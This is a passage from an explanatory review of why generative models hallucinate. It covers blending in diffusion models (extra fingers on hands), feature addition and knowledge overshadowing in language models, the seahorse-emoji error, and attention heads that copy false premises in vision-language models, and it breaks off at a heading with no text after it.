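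In the hand experiment, a model trained on 5,000 photographs of hands against a white background drew some hands with missing fingers and others with six to eight fingers. Aithal and colleagues treat the extra fingers as analogous to the second square, but did not show that malformed hands lie between two kinds of normal hand inside the network.

Triaridis, Graikos and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance*, identified a possible case of blending. Photographs of the backs of left and right hands have the thumb on opposite sides, and some generated hands had a thumb on each side. Other errors, such as five fingers and no thumb, don't match a blend of the dataset's classes.

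### Unstable predictions as a warning sign

At each step, the network's noise estimate implies a prediction of the finished image. This prediction soon settles for a valid sample, but it keeps fluctuating for a sample between two clusters, where a small movement can change it considerably. Aithal and colleagues measured the variance of the prediction over a range of steps and discarded the samples with the highest variance. On synthetic datasets, they report removing over 95% of the invalid samples while keeping 96% of the valid ones.

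For the numbers, the researchers measured the variance near the end of generation. For the shapes, they measured it from step 850 to step 700 in a countdown from 1,000, because the image had usually settled by step 700. The best range therefore has to be found separately for each model.

The filter was less accurate on hands, where it removed 80% of the malformed images and kept 81% of the normal ones. The labelled set contained 40 malformed hands and 88 normal ones, so filtering would reduce the malformed share from 31% to about 10%.

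Later tests of this filter gave mixed results. Triaridis and colleagues found that discarding the most variable 10% of images reduced malformed hands by only about 9%, even after a search for good settings. Sobieski, Tivnan and colleagues (*Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, 2026) found it highly effective on a different model that generates hands, though they chose the range of steps that gave the best result.

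Another measure, local intrinsic dimension, worked better in their test. It is roughly the number of independent ways an image could vary while remaining among the model's possible outputs. Malformed hands had higher values, perhaps because the number of fingers had become one of the things that could vary.

### Sharpening the score

If smoothing causes these errors, making the score steeper between clusters should reduce them. Chandran, Anumasa and Liu (2025) did this during generation, without retraining the model, in *Laplacian Score Sharpening for Mitigating Hallucination in Diffusion Models*. They subtracted a small multiple of the score's second derivative, which is large where the score bends sharply and near zero inside a cluster. Out of 100,000 samples, the number between clusters fell from 250 to 28 for clusters on a line and from 1,627 to 365 for clusters on a grid.

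Sharpening worked less well on images. On the shapes dataset, it cut the share of images with a repeated shape from 6.0% to 2.1%, but raised the share of blank images from 1.3% to 5.3%. It moved samples out of the gap but did not reliably turn them into valid images, so the share of good images barely changed, at 92%.

Triaridis and colleagues argue that sharpening should also be selective, because some blending is useful. An intermediate skin tone adds variety, but an intermediate finger position can produce an impossible hand. At each step of their method, a classifier finds the most likely class and the sampler pushes the image towards it. This reduced errors by 74% on a dataset where each image should contain only one type of shape, and by 45% on hands. Some of the hand errors it reduced were not blends of the chosen classes, so the reduction doesn't show that blending caused all of them.

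Bhosale and colleagues instead added a penalty during training for scores that were too smooth. They tested models that denoise pixels directly and models that first compress the image, as many large systems do. The table gives the percentage of invalid images.

| Dataset | Pixel model | Pixel model, sharpened | Compressed model | Compressed model, sharpened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | 29.5 | 3.0 | 7.2 | 4.7 |
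| Playing cards | 22.4 | 2.3 | 17.6 | 7.6 |
| Hands | 23.3 | 5.2 | 19.7 | 16.5 |
| Chessboards | 71.0 | 56.0 | 11.7 | 9.3 |

Hands improved much less in the compressed model. The pixel model's images of hands also improved on general quality measures, so sharpening may have helped for reasons other than closing gaps. The baseline is also uncertain, because another test in the same paper found that 11% of hands were malformed without sharpening.

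The chess results are useful because software can check whether a position is legal and whether it appeared in the training data. Sharpening reduced illegal positions and increased the share that were legal and new, so fewer errors did not mean more copying in this case.

Evidence from large text-to-image systems is limited. In a user study by Triaridis and colleagues, every participant perceived fewer hallucinations with their method. On Stable Diffusion XL, Sobieski and colleagues tested a correction that lowers local intrinsic dimension and pushes images towards peaks in the model's distribution. The rate of malformed hands fell from 77.1% to 53.1%. The test used only 64 images and a prompt chosen because it produced clear errors, so 77.1% is not the system's usual rate. No single setting corrected every type of error.

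### Why some smoothing is necessary

Since the exact score leads only to copies, a model needs some smoothing to produce anything new. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, studied when networks lose this smoothness. They trained U-Nets on between 128 and 32,768 small grey images of celebrity faces and checked the outputs throughout training. They counted a generated face as a copy if the nearest training face was less than a third as far away as the next nearest.

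The network began producing good faces after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the dataset. It began copying training images later, after about 300 steps per image in the dataset, or roughly 300,000 steps for 1,000 images and nearly 10 million for 32,768. Between the two times, it produced good faces that weren't copies. By these figures, a network trained on fewer than about 330 images would begin copying before it produced good faces.

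Networks tend to learn smooth functions before irregular ones. At low noise, the score of a finite dataset combines a broad shape that reflects faces in general with many fine irregularities around individual images. The network learns the broad shape first and starts copying training images later. Copying began later for larger datasets even when every training step used all the images, so how often the network sees each image doesn't explain the delay. Wider networks reached both stages sooner.

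Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, confirmed on CIFAR-10 that the time before copying begins grows in proportion to the number of training images. They consider it largely settled that large models avoid copying because training stops long before copying would begin. They think the more important open question is what a network learns before then.

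In *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026) partly explain why networks trained on separate parts of a dataset turn the same noise into similar pictures. Much of the similarity came from the parts' shared mean and covariance. When the researchers divided the data so that these statistics differed, the pictures were much less similar.

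*An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli, 2026) calculates when copying begins in models that predict each pixel from only part of the information in the noisy image. Such a model copies a training image when that part carries more information about the original than the logarithm of the number of training images. For 50,000 training images, the threshold is about 15.6 bits. Below it, several training images remain plausible, and the prediction averages over them.

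The same calculation explains why the window has to shrink as noise falls. At high noise, each pixel carries information in proportion to 1/σ², so a window *L* pixels wide carries about *L*²/σ². Setting this equal to the logarithm of the number of images *N* gives the width at which copying starts:

$$L_c\propto\sigma\sqrt{\ln N}$$

Halving the noise halves this width. Going from 50,000 images to 2.5 billion makes it only about 1.4 times as wide. A wider window leads to copying, and a much narrower one misses relationships the model needs to denoise accurately.

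Hunt and colleagues found that their local models closely predicted individual pictures from U-Nets with attention and from diffusion transformers, but only early in training. Agreement peaked after roughly 10 to 30 passes through the data and then slowly declined. Their theory doesn't include the training process, so it can't explain why networks resemble local models at that stage.

Whether smoothing is useful or harmful depends on which examples it connects. Smoothing between two photographs of normal left hands can produce a new left hand, while smoothing between a left hand and a right hand can produce a hand with two thumbs. A single limit on smoothness can't easily separate these cases, because two normal hands with different skin tones may differ in more pixels than a normal hand and the same hand with an extra finger.

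### Two explanations of malformed hands

Smoothing and locality can each produce errors without the other. Models trained on single numbers, which have no patches, still generate numbers between clusters. Kamb and Ganguli's patch formula produced the same three-legged trousers as trained networks did, even though the formula involves no trained network that could smooth the score.

Errors in generated hands are harder to assign to one cause. A model could put a thumb on each side of a hand by blending left and right hands, or by matching two distant windows of the image to patches that contain a thumb. The repeated squares are equally ambiguous, because a network that processes the top and bottom of an image separately could draw a square in both without blending examples.

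The stability of the predicted image is a clue to whether an extra finger comes from blending or from small windows. Blending should make the prediction waver between different hands. With small windows, each window may settle early on a clean finger, so the prediction can be steady even though the hand is wrong. This may be why the variance filter missed some malformed hands, but it may also have measured variance at the wrong steps.

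Changing the training data would be a stronger test. Researchers could train one model only on the backs of right hands in a single pose, and another on the same number of images of left and right hands in that pose. If blending causes errors such as double thumbs, they should largely disappear from the first model's images, because it was trained on only one kind of hand. If locality causes extra fingers, they should remain in both models' images, because the windows late in generation would still be too small to include the whole hand.

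## Language models that join ideas and facts seldom found together

Like image models, language models combine material from separate training examples. They do this in the residual stream, where several features can be active at once. The stream has thousands of dimensions, so it can represent a great many features as nearly perpendicular directions, and adding one feature barely changes the others.

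Suppose the stream at the last position is a sum of features $f_k$ with strengths $a_k$. Apart from a rescaling step before the output, the logit of token $y$ is then

$$z_y=u_y\cdot\sum_k a_k f_k=\sum_k a_k\,(u_y\cdot f_k)$$

where $u_y$ is the row of the final matrix that belongs to $y$. Every active feature makes its own contribution to every token. After "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a "Texas" feature might add 3 to the logits of "Austin" and "Houston", while a "say a capital" feature adds 3 to "Austin" and "Sacramento". "Austin" gets 6 and the other two get 3, so "Austin" is about 20 times as likely as either at a temperature of 1.

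The sum works the same way for features that were never active together during training, such as those for two concepts that never appeared together in the training text. Some token will still have the highest logit, and that token may be a good answer or a false one.

### Exchanging one concept for another

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used the Dallas prompt to study Anthropic's small model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their attribution graph showed "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to favour "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". When they suppressed the "say a capital" features instead, it gave answers that weren't capitals.

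They also asked a model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. By swapping features, they could change the operation (from opposite to synonym), the word (from "small" to "hot") or the language without changing the other two. Features from an English prompt worked in all three languages.

These swaps are good evidence that the model represents the parts separately and combines them when needed. But the synonym features took effect only at about four times their normal strength, so the swaps are less natural than they sound. The model's outputs also weren't new, since plenty of text names the capital of California. To show that a model has produced a new combination, researchers need a task for which they know every training example.

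### Scoring new combinations

In *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) designed four such tasks, two of which test combinational creativity, Boden's term for joining familiar ideas. In the sibling task, a hidden network links each parent to its own children, and the model has to produce two children followed by the parent they share. The model sees only sample triplets, so it must store the links in its weights. The researchers compare this to the joke that spies wear sneakers. The joke ends with "sneakers", the word that connects spies with shoes, but its author has to think of that word first. In the triangle task, the model must produce three points that are all linked to one another.

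The other two tasks test exploratory creativity, the search for new patterns within fixed rules. In the circle task, the model writes a list of pairs that form a closed loop when rearranged, such as 4–7, 2–4, 7–2. The line task is similar, but the pairs form a chain with two ends. Renaming the points doesn't make an output new, because only the arrangement counts.

One score covers validity, novelty and diversity:

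$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{distinct outputs that are valid and absent from the training set}}{\text{all outputs}}$$

Suppose a model generates 100 outputs, of which 30 break the rule and 40 copy training examples. If 10 of the remaining 30 are repeats, the score is 0.20. Software can check all of this exactly, which nobody can do for a short story. But "valid" means only that an output obeys the rule, so the score leaves out much of what people value in creative work.

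### Why predicting one token at a time leads to copying

In the sibling task, ordinary training shows the model both correct children before it predicts the parent, so the model only has to look up the parent they share. Nagarajan and colleagues call this shortcut a Clever Hans cheat, after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's cues. Once the model has learned the shortcut, it predicts the parent so well that training no longer teaches it to choose a parent before generating the children.

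The model then has to learn directly which second child can follow each first child. With 10 parents of 50 children each, there are 24,500 such ordered pairs, whereas a model that chose the parent first would need to learn only 500 parent-child links. If the training set contains only some of these pairs, the model tends to memorise those.

To test this explanation, Nagarajan and colleagues added a second training objective, in which the model predicts all the tokens of an example at once, with none of them given as input. This removes the shortcut, because the model can no longer use the children to predict the parent. Scores for Gemma, a Google model with two billion parameters, rose nearly fivefold on the sibling and triangle tasks, and the model copied much less of its training data.

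Text diffusion models, which start from a fully masked sequence and fill it in over several steps, also did better, scoring up to five times as high as a transformer of similar size trained to predict the next token. The extra objective helped that small transformer little or not at all. On news summaries, it made larger models only slightly more varied at a given quality.

### Putting the randomness in the input

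Nagarajan and colleagues also tried a method they call seed-conditioning, which puts the randomness in the input instead of in the choice of each token. They attached a string of random characters, the seed, to each training example, then gave the trained model new seeds. Different seeds led to different valid outputs even when the software always chose the most likely token. Without seeds, the Gemma model produced almost nothing new when it drew tokens at random, because it kept repeating itself.

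A seed may work by fixing one idea before the first token. Without a seed, the model has to keep many ideas open and choose among them token by token. The researchers call this speculation and say they don't understand why arbitrary strings help at all. In the smaller model, the advantage on two tasks depended on a common setting that limits each draw to the 50 most likely tokens. Seeds also require special training, and whether they help with realistic text is unknown.

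All these experiments tested models that learn from examples and answer directly. A model that writes out long reasoning, as OpenAI's did for the October mathematics manuscripts, can try several ideas in text before choosing one, so the shortcut may limit it less.

### Planning a rhyme

Claude 3.5 Haiku can choose the last word of a line before writing the rest. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line had begun. The sound of "grab it" had activated rhyme features, which in turn activated both candidates. The researchers had expected the model to improvise, choosing a word that fitted the sound and the sense only when it reached the end of the line.

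Suppressing the "rabbit" features made the model write a different line, ending in "habit". Injecting a "green" feature from another poem produced a line ending in "green". Steering worked only when applied at the line break. The planned word also affected the middle of the line, since the "rabbit" features helped produce the word "like", which sets up the comparison.

In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. The results were not always good poetry. One couplet about a flawless bot named Claude ended with the bot trying "to be helpful and green". The model built a grammatical line around a word that had nothing to do with the poem.

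Lindsey and colleagues found planned rhyme words in about half the poems they examined. In the rest, the model may not have planned, or their tools may have missed some of the features. They say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the cases they published are successes. Their results show that the model sometimes plans its rhymes, but we can't tell from them how often it does.

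This result is compatible with the sibling experiments. Nagarajan and colleagues argue that next-token training makes planning harder to learn, but not impossible. They expect the disadvantage to shrink as the training set grows, and a commercial model's training text presumably contains a lot of rhyming verse.

### When a common association displaces a rarer one

Adding features together can also lead to a false answer. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that named Kim Jong Un when asked for a famous singer in North Korea. Suppose "North Korea" adds 6 to the logit for Kim and 1 to the logit for a real North Korean singer, while "singer" adds 0 to the first and 3 to the second. The totals are 6 and 4, so Kim is about seven times as likely, because "North Korea" outweighs "singer" even though both concepts are active. Hallucination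 here means a false statement, often one that also conflicts with a condition in the prompt.

Zhang and colleagues call this knowledge overshadowing. A simple sign of it, described in the earlier paper *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024), is that removing the weaker of two conditions in the prompt barely changes the model's output probabilities. In the example, the model would give much the same answer without the word "singer".

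To find out what causes overshadowing, Zhang and colleagues trained models from scratch on artificial statements made of randomly chosen tokens. The statements came in two groups that shared most of their tokens but had different endings, much as "Happy New" leads to "Year" and "Happy Groundhog" leads to "Day". One group was between 2 and 100 times as common as the other. The researchers then measured how often the model gave the common ending to a prompt from the rare group, and divided this by how often it gave the common ending correctly. The resulting rate, *R*, fitted a logarithm:

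$$R(P)=\alpha\log\frac{P}{P_c}$$

Here *P* is the ratio of common to rare statements, and *α* and $P_c$ are constants. Increasing the ratio from 2:1 to 10:1 raises the rate as much as increasing it from 10:1 to 50:1. Every training statement was correct, so false training data can't explain these errors.

The rate followed the same kind of curve as the prompt grew longer relative to its distinctive part. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", the distinctive part is one token out of seven, by the researchers' count. Lengthening the rest of the prompt can produce the error in a model that is already trained. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, about a dead cat in Schrödinger's box, it put the chance of finding the cat alive at 0%. When they described the box's contents at greater length but kept the word "dead", it answered 50%, as in the original thought experiment,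 where the cat starts out alive.

The curves from artificial data also predicted error rates in existing models that the researchers had fine-tuned on invented facts, with an average relative error of 8.0%. These curves can't hold indefinitely, because a logarithm keeps growing while *R* should level off near 1, where the distinctive part has no effect. A third curve, in which larger models overshadow more, is less convincing because it mixes several model families. It also stops at 13 billion parameters, so it provides little evidence about the much larger models in use now.

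A model may still retain a rarer fact that a more common one overshadows. Zhang and colleagues developed a decoding method that runs the model with and without the neglected word and favours the tokens that the word makes more likely. Suppose that including "African" in a question about machine-learning researchers lowers the probability of Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian, from 40% to 30% and raises that of an African researcher from 1% to 5%. Bengio is still the most likely answer, but the method selects the African researcher because the word made that name five times as likely.

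This raised the share of correct answers on overshadowed questions about time from 41.4% to 65.0% in a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, without retraining. For many of the remaining questions, the rarer association may have been missing or too weak to recover.

### Fragments of a prompt that each favour an answer

A fragment of the prompt can favour a wrong answer even when its words aren't next to each other. Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, measure the association between a fragment *s* and an output *o* as

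$$\Psi(o,s)=\log\frac{P(o\mid s)}{P(o)}$$

If "Elton John" appears in 1% of all outputs but in 5% of those whose prompts mention *The Lion King*, the association is log 5. When prompt fragments act independently, their associations add, so their effects on the probability multiply. A second fragment that triples the chance of "Elton John" would raise it from 5% to 15%. Real fragments are rarely independent, so this is an approximation.

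The example comes from a test on OLMo, an open model with public training data. The prompt described a successful singer born in New York whose name began with "El". Elvis Crespo would have been correct, but the model also produced singers born elsewhere. Adding that the singer "never watched the Lion King" made Elton John, who composed songs for the film, more likely. Mentioning the film was enough to cause this, even though the added sentence gives no reason to choose him.

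Sun and colleagues prove that transformer layers can represent many such fragments as nearly perpendicular directions, which later weights can link to particular outputs. To see whether trained models actually do this, they searched for the fragments that most reliably reproduced a given error when other words replaced the rest of the prompt.

In one case, researchers asked GPT-4o to summarise a research paper and gave only its web address. The model instead described the paper that introduced Adam, a widely used training method. Their search traced the error to pieces of the address, including the digits 141. Addresses on that site contain the year and month, and Adam appeared in late 2014, which may explain the link. The model still named Adam when the researchers kept those pieces and replaced the other words with random tokens or with a sentence about a cat jumping over the moon.

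Across seven kinds of question, the new method's fragments, which made up half the prompt, reproduced the error 46.5% of the time in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Fragments chosen by the best standard method reproduced it 19.8% of the time. The comparison slightly favors the new method, which searches for nearly the same quantity that the test measures. But even when only a quarter of the prompt was kept and random tokens replaced the rest, the errors appeared more than 20% of the time, so the fragments clearly had some effect of their own.

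Sun and colleagues also looked for the fragments in about 400 million documents from OLMo's training data. The more often a fragment and the false answer appeared in the same documents, the more often the fragment reproduced the error, with a correlation of 0.72. They didn't retrain the model without those documents, so the link could have another cause. Zhang and colleagues did control the training data, but they used artificial statements much simpler than the real text in Sun and colleagues' study, so the two studies support each other by covering different gaps in the evidence.

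The researchers' analysis of training also suggests why models favor common associations. In a simplified transformer, the correction to an association is limited by how often the fragment occurs multiplied by how wrong the prediction is. If two predictions are equally wrong, a fragment found in one example in a thousand can receive a correction 1,000 times as large as a fragment found in one in a million.

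*Distributional Semantics Tracing* (Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues, 2025) follows the competition through a model's layers. It combines the search for fragments with patching to estimate how strongly the model links the concepts in a prompt. In one test, a version of Qwen had to interpret an ambiguous word in a passage about a river. The wrong association, with money, began to compete with the right one at layer 15 and was stronger by layer 28, which the researchers call the commitment layer.

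Bhatia and colleagues score each case by dividing the strength of the correct links by the strength of all active links. Hallucination increased as this score fell, with a correlation of −0.863. This is partly to be expected, because a model should give more wrong answers when the wrong link is stronger. They attribute the errors to a fast associative pathway overpowering a slower one that uses context, but acknowledge that they have not isolated these pathways causally. The study's main contribution is its evidence about timing, which suggests that the wrong answer gains strength over many layers before the model produces a token.

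### The seahorse emoji

In 2025, many language models firmly but wrongly stated that a seahorse emoji exists. When asked to show it, they often produced a series of other emoji. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a unicorn emoji, corrected itself, then wrote a wave emoji and corrected itself again, according to Futurism's *In Its Confusion*.

Theia Vogel, an AI researcher, examined the problem with the logit lens, a technique that applies the model's final matrix to the residual stream at earlier layers to see which tokens the model would predict at that point. According to an explanation that the blog post *Is there a seahorse emoji?* credits to Brian Huang, a model has to build a vector close to the one for an emoji's output token to produce that emoji. When asked for a seahorse emoji, it builds roughly "seahorse" plus "emoji". The same method works for lobster and squid emoji, which exist, but no output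 token matches a seahorse emoji.

The last step must output a token even though no seahorse emoji exists. Suppose each token's logit is the sum of its match with "seahorse" and its match with "emoji", and a perfect match on either counts as 5. A real seahorse emoji would score 10. A tropical fish emoji might score 3 + 5 = 8, and the plain word "seahorse" 5 + 0 = 5. The model outputs the fish because the only token that would score higher is missing. Many emoji take more than one token, so the real calculation is longer. The model can identify the fish as a mistake only after writing it, and may then make another mistake.

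The false belief that a seahorse emoji exists is a separate error. Vogel, quoted in *llms and the seahorse emoji*, suggests two sources for it. Many people wrongly remember such an emoji, so the claim may be common in training text. Models may also generalise from the many other sea animals that have emoji. The Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard that defines emoji, rejected a proposal for a seahorse in 2018.

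Opper, a company that puts one question to several models, later got mixed answers when it asked whether a seahorse emoji exists. In its poll *Is there a seahorse emoji*, all six models answered yes, though Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a squid and then retracted its claim in the same answer. In another poll, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered no, while Grok 4.20 answered yes and gave a made-up Unicode code. In a third, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5 answered no and GPT-5 answered yes. Each model answered only once per poll, so the results don't give error rates. A model that correctly answers no might also still form the combined vector if a user told it to print the emoji.

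### Whether anything inside the model marks a false combination

A rhyme has many acceptable endings, and the sibling task accepts any new triplet that obeys the rule. A question about a particular singer may have only one right answer, so a model can combine two concepts that fit together well and still produce a falsehood. In the overshadowing cases, the answer also fails to meet one of the conditions, because a more common association outweighs that condition. The "rabbit" line succeeds because the word both rhymes and makes sense after a carrot.

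None of these studies found an internal signal that marks a combination as false. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that activate for familiar names, but a familiar name can still be the wrong answer. When researchers injected "green", the model wrote towards it much as it wrote towards "rabbit". The score from Bhatia and colleagues separates correct from incorrect links only after someone has determined which are correct.

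The most practical test so far is to remove a condition from the request and see whether the output probabilities change. *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* reports that a version of this test accurately predicts overshadowing errors before the model generates an answer. However, it would probably miss the seahorse error, because removing "seahorse" from the request would change the output considerably. The test would therefore indicate that the model had used both concepts, even though the answer would still be a fish.

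## Attention to the wrong words or image regions

A model can combine two facts from a prompt only after its attention heads bring both to the position where it predicts the next token. If a head attends to the wrong place, later layers receive the wrong information, and the model may write a fluent answer that the input doesn't support. This is the main sense of hallucination here. With the same error, an image generator may omit or alter something requested in the prompt.

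### How a small change in scores redirects a head

At position *i*, an attention head gives position *j* a weight proportional to $e^{s_{ij}}$, where the score $s_{ij}=q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d$ compares the query at *i* with the key at *j*. Because the weights depend exponentially on the scores, a modest change in scores can move most of the weight to different positions.

Suppose a company report gives revenue of 40 million for 2025 and 30 million for 2024, and the model is about to state the 2025 figure. An attention head gives "40" a score of 6, "30" a score of 4, and 20 other tokens a score of 0. "40" then gets 84% of the weight and "30" gets 11%. If the score for "40" falls by 1.5 and the score for "30" rises by 1.5, the weights become 25% and 69%, so the head draws mostly on the 2024 figure.

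A head can also spread its attention too widely when the prompt gets longer, even if the scores don't change. With the original scores of 6 and 4 but 2,000 other tokens instead of 20, "40" gets only 16% of the weight, and irrelevant tokens get 81%.

Even when an attention head attends to the right token, stored knowledge can outweigh its effect. The head might put nearly all its attention on "40" and add 3 to that token's logit, while feed-forward layers add 5 to the logit of "35", a forecast the model learned in training. If the two logits are otherwise equal, "35" is about seven times as likely as "40".

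An attention map can show that attention is misplaced or diffuse, but not what the model then does with the information. In *PRISM*'s (2026) maps, attention was diffuse when the model answered from memory despite a passage that contradicted what it had learned. When the model lacked the relevant knowledge and the passage was misleading, attention concentrated on the misleading words. The maps are consistent with all three faults, but they don't establish whether the attention pattern caused the wrong answer.

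### Attention glitches

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to isolate faulty attention in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, using a task that needs only one bit of memory. They trained networks on sequences built from three instructions (write, ignore and read), each followed by a 0 or a 1. After "read", the model must repeat the bit that followed the latest "write". In "write 0, ignore 1, write 1, ignore 0, read", the answer is 1. In principle, one attention head can do this by putting all its weight on the latest write.

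In the training sequences, 80% of the instructions were "ignore" and writes came about ten instructions apart. The researchers tested the networks on two rarer kinds of sequence. In sparse sequences, writes were about 100 instructions apart. In dense ones, nearly half the instructions were writes, so the right one had many others nearby. A transformer with 19 million parameters made occasional errors on both kinds. An LSTM, an older kind of network that updates a running memory at each token, was trained on a twentieth as many examples and made no errors in 100 separate training runs.

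Liu and colleagues called the transformer's errors attention glitches and found more than one possible cause. Long sequences can dilute attention, as in the example with 2,000 extra tokens, but a head can also concentrate its attention on the wrong position. Penalising diffuse attention during training cut errors by about a factor of ten, yet some of the resulting models put almost all their attention weight on the wrong write instruction.

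Adding sparse and dense sequences to the training data reduced errors the most, and in six of 25 runs the researchers then detected none. The architecture can therefore perform the task, and the glitches come from how it generalises when the training data contain few difficult cases. Liu and colleagues suggested that glitches also explain some errors in large language models, but they didn't test this.

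### Copying heads and stored knowledge

A common way to reduce false answers is to retrieve relevant documents and put them in the prompt, but models sometimes contradict the documents. In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) studied why this happens in a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, using cases where the retrieved text was accurate.

Researchers focused on copying heads, which tend to raise the logit of the tokens they read. To measure how well the model used a document, they took the 10% of the document's tokens that a head attended to most and compared their internal representations with that of the token being written. Of the model's 1,024 heads, 1,006 scored higher on truthful answers than on unsupported ones. The researchers also measured how much each feed-forward layer changed the predicted probabilities, and found that the later layers changed them more when the answer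 was unsupported.

Despite the heads' low scores, when the researchers examined unsupported answers, GPT-4o judged that attention had picked out the right passage 77.5% of the time. The information had reached the model but had too little effect on the answer.

To test for causation, Sun, Zang and colleagues replaced the attention scores of 32 copying heads with random numbers and, separately, multiplied the output of five late feed-forward layers by ten. Both changes lowered the likelihood of truthful answers more than the same changes to nearby heads and layers did, so these components clearly matter for truthfulness. However, a tenfold increase is so drastic that it reveals little about how ordinary errors arise. Gentler changes in the opposite direction are more relevant. When an error seemed likely, the researchers strengthened the copying heads and weakened the feed-forward layers,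 which made answers somewhat more truthful, again with GPT-4o as judge.

### Removing heads that copy a false number

Vision-language models, which write replies to images and text, allow a cleaner test because the prompt can contradict the image. Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, chose images whose objects a model could count correctly. They asked the model to describe between one and five more objects than the image contained, such as four waterlilies when there were three.

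When the image contained two to four objects, the models usually reported the true number, but followed the prompt instead in roughly 20–40% of cases. With more objects, they followed the prompt up to 80–90% of the time. One reply described 59 cats in a picture of nine. The models had also been less sure of their counts for these larger groups.

The researchers replaced each head's output with its average, which removes what the head had taken from the prompt. They ranked the heads by how often this corrected a false count, then removed the top few together. The table gives the percentage of replies before and after.

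| Model | Heads removed | False count, before | False count, random heads removed | False count, chosen heads removed | True count, before | True count, chosen heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 10 | 42.6 | 37.8 | 1.4 | 45.7 | 77.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 3 | 56.5 | 54.6 | 3.2 | 37.7 | 70.7 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 10 | 64.1 | 58.3 | 10.2 | 30.5 | 70.9 |

Removing random heads from the same layers had little effect, so the improvement depended on which heads the researchers removed. When the prompt named the wrong colour, removing the chosen heads also reduced the share of replies that repeated it, from 99% to 5% in LLaVA-OneVision but only from 85% to 45% in Janus-Pro.

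The side effects were small. On ordinary counting questions, accuracy rose by about four points in LLaVA-OneVision and changed by about one point in the others. Qwen2-VL's score for repeating a sentence on request fell from 100% to 96%, and two of the models lost one or two points on a broad test of visual skills.

Many of the heads were in the first layer, where the model has done little to combine text and image. Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-OneVision, which have the same underlying language model, shared half of their ten most influential heads, including the top two. This suggests that the copying comes mainly from the language model, not from the parts added for vision.

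Rudman and colleagues found no consistent attention pattern in these heads that would identify them as copying the prompt or ignoring the image. After they removed the heads, attention elsewhere in the model shifted towards the image, most of all in LLaVA-OneVision. Removing the heads caused that shift, so it can't show that too little attention to the image caused the original errors.

### Heads that drive errors and heads that resist them

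Some heads work against a false premise. To find both kinds, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination*, ran five vision-language models on pairs of questions about the same image. One question assumed something false, such as the presence of an absent object, and the other was neutral. The researchers measured the model's preference for the false answer as

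$$\mathcal L=\log p(\text{false answer})-\log p(\text{true answer})$$

They then copied one head's activity from the neutral run into the misleading run. The head's importance is the resulting drop in $\mathcal L$. If the false answer was originally twice as likely as the true one and the copying makes them equally likely, the importance is log 2, or about 0.69. Positive importance means the head was moving the model toward the false answer, and negative importance means it was moving the model away from it.

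Averaged over 256 examples, the driving heads had about 1.5 times the total importance of the resisting heads, but resistance was more concentrated. The top five resisting heads accounted for 27% of all resistance, while the top five driving heads accounted for 14% of the push towards error.

Patching measures one head at a time, so Jiang and colleagues also removed whole groups of heads while the models wrote their answers. Removing the driving heads reduced errors in all five models, while removing the resisting heads increased them. Removing random heads changed little. When the researchers removed equal numbers of driving and resisting heads, the error rate often returned to its original level or rose above it.

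Since the driving heads may help with other questions, the researchers also built a version that removes them only when a detector finds a conflict between text and image. The table shows error rates on misleading questions and how this selective version affects accuracy on ordinary questions.

| Model | Driving heads removed | Errors, intact (%) | Errors, heads always removed (%) | Errors, heads selectively removed (%) | Ordinary accuracy, selective removal (points) |
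|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30 | 28.8 | 22.5 | 24.1 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 30 | 30.5 | 25.9 | 26.4 | −0.1 |
| InternVL3-8B | 47 | 69.0 | 42.9 | 46.8 | −4.7 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 50 | 44.4 | 22.4 | 26.2 | −1.9 |
| LLaVA-7B | 64 | 86.4 | 66.1 | 67.6 | −6.5 |

The heads were identified using tests with absent objects, but removing them also reduced errors about objects' properties and relations. They seem to carry several kinds of false premises.

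Most of the false-premise errors remained in four of the five models, whereas Rudman and colleagues nearly eliminated copied numbers by removing three to ten heads. A false premise about an object may affect the answer in more ways than a wrong number, which is a single item to copy. Rudman and colleagues' models could also count the objects when asked directly. The two studies found influential heads in different parts of the network, mostly early layers for the false numbers and middle to late layers for the false premises. They used different models and methods, so the task alone may not explain this difference, but it makes a single set of "hallucination heads" unlikely.

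### Dropped objects and misplaced colours

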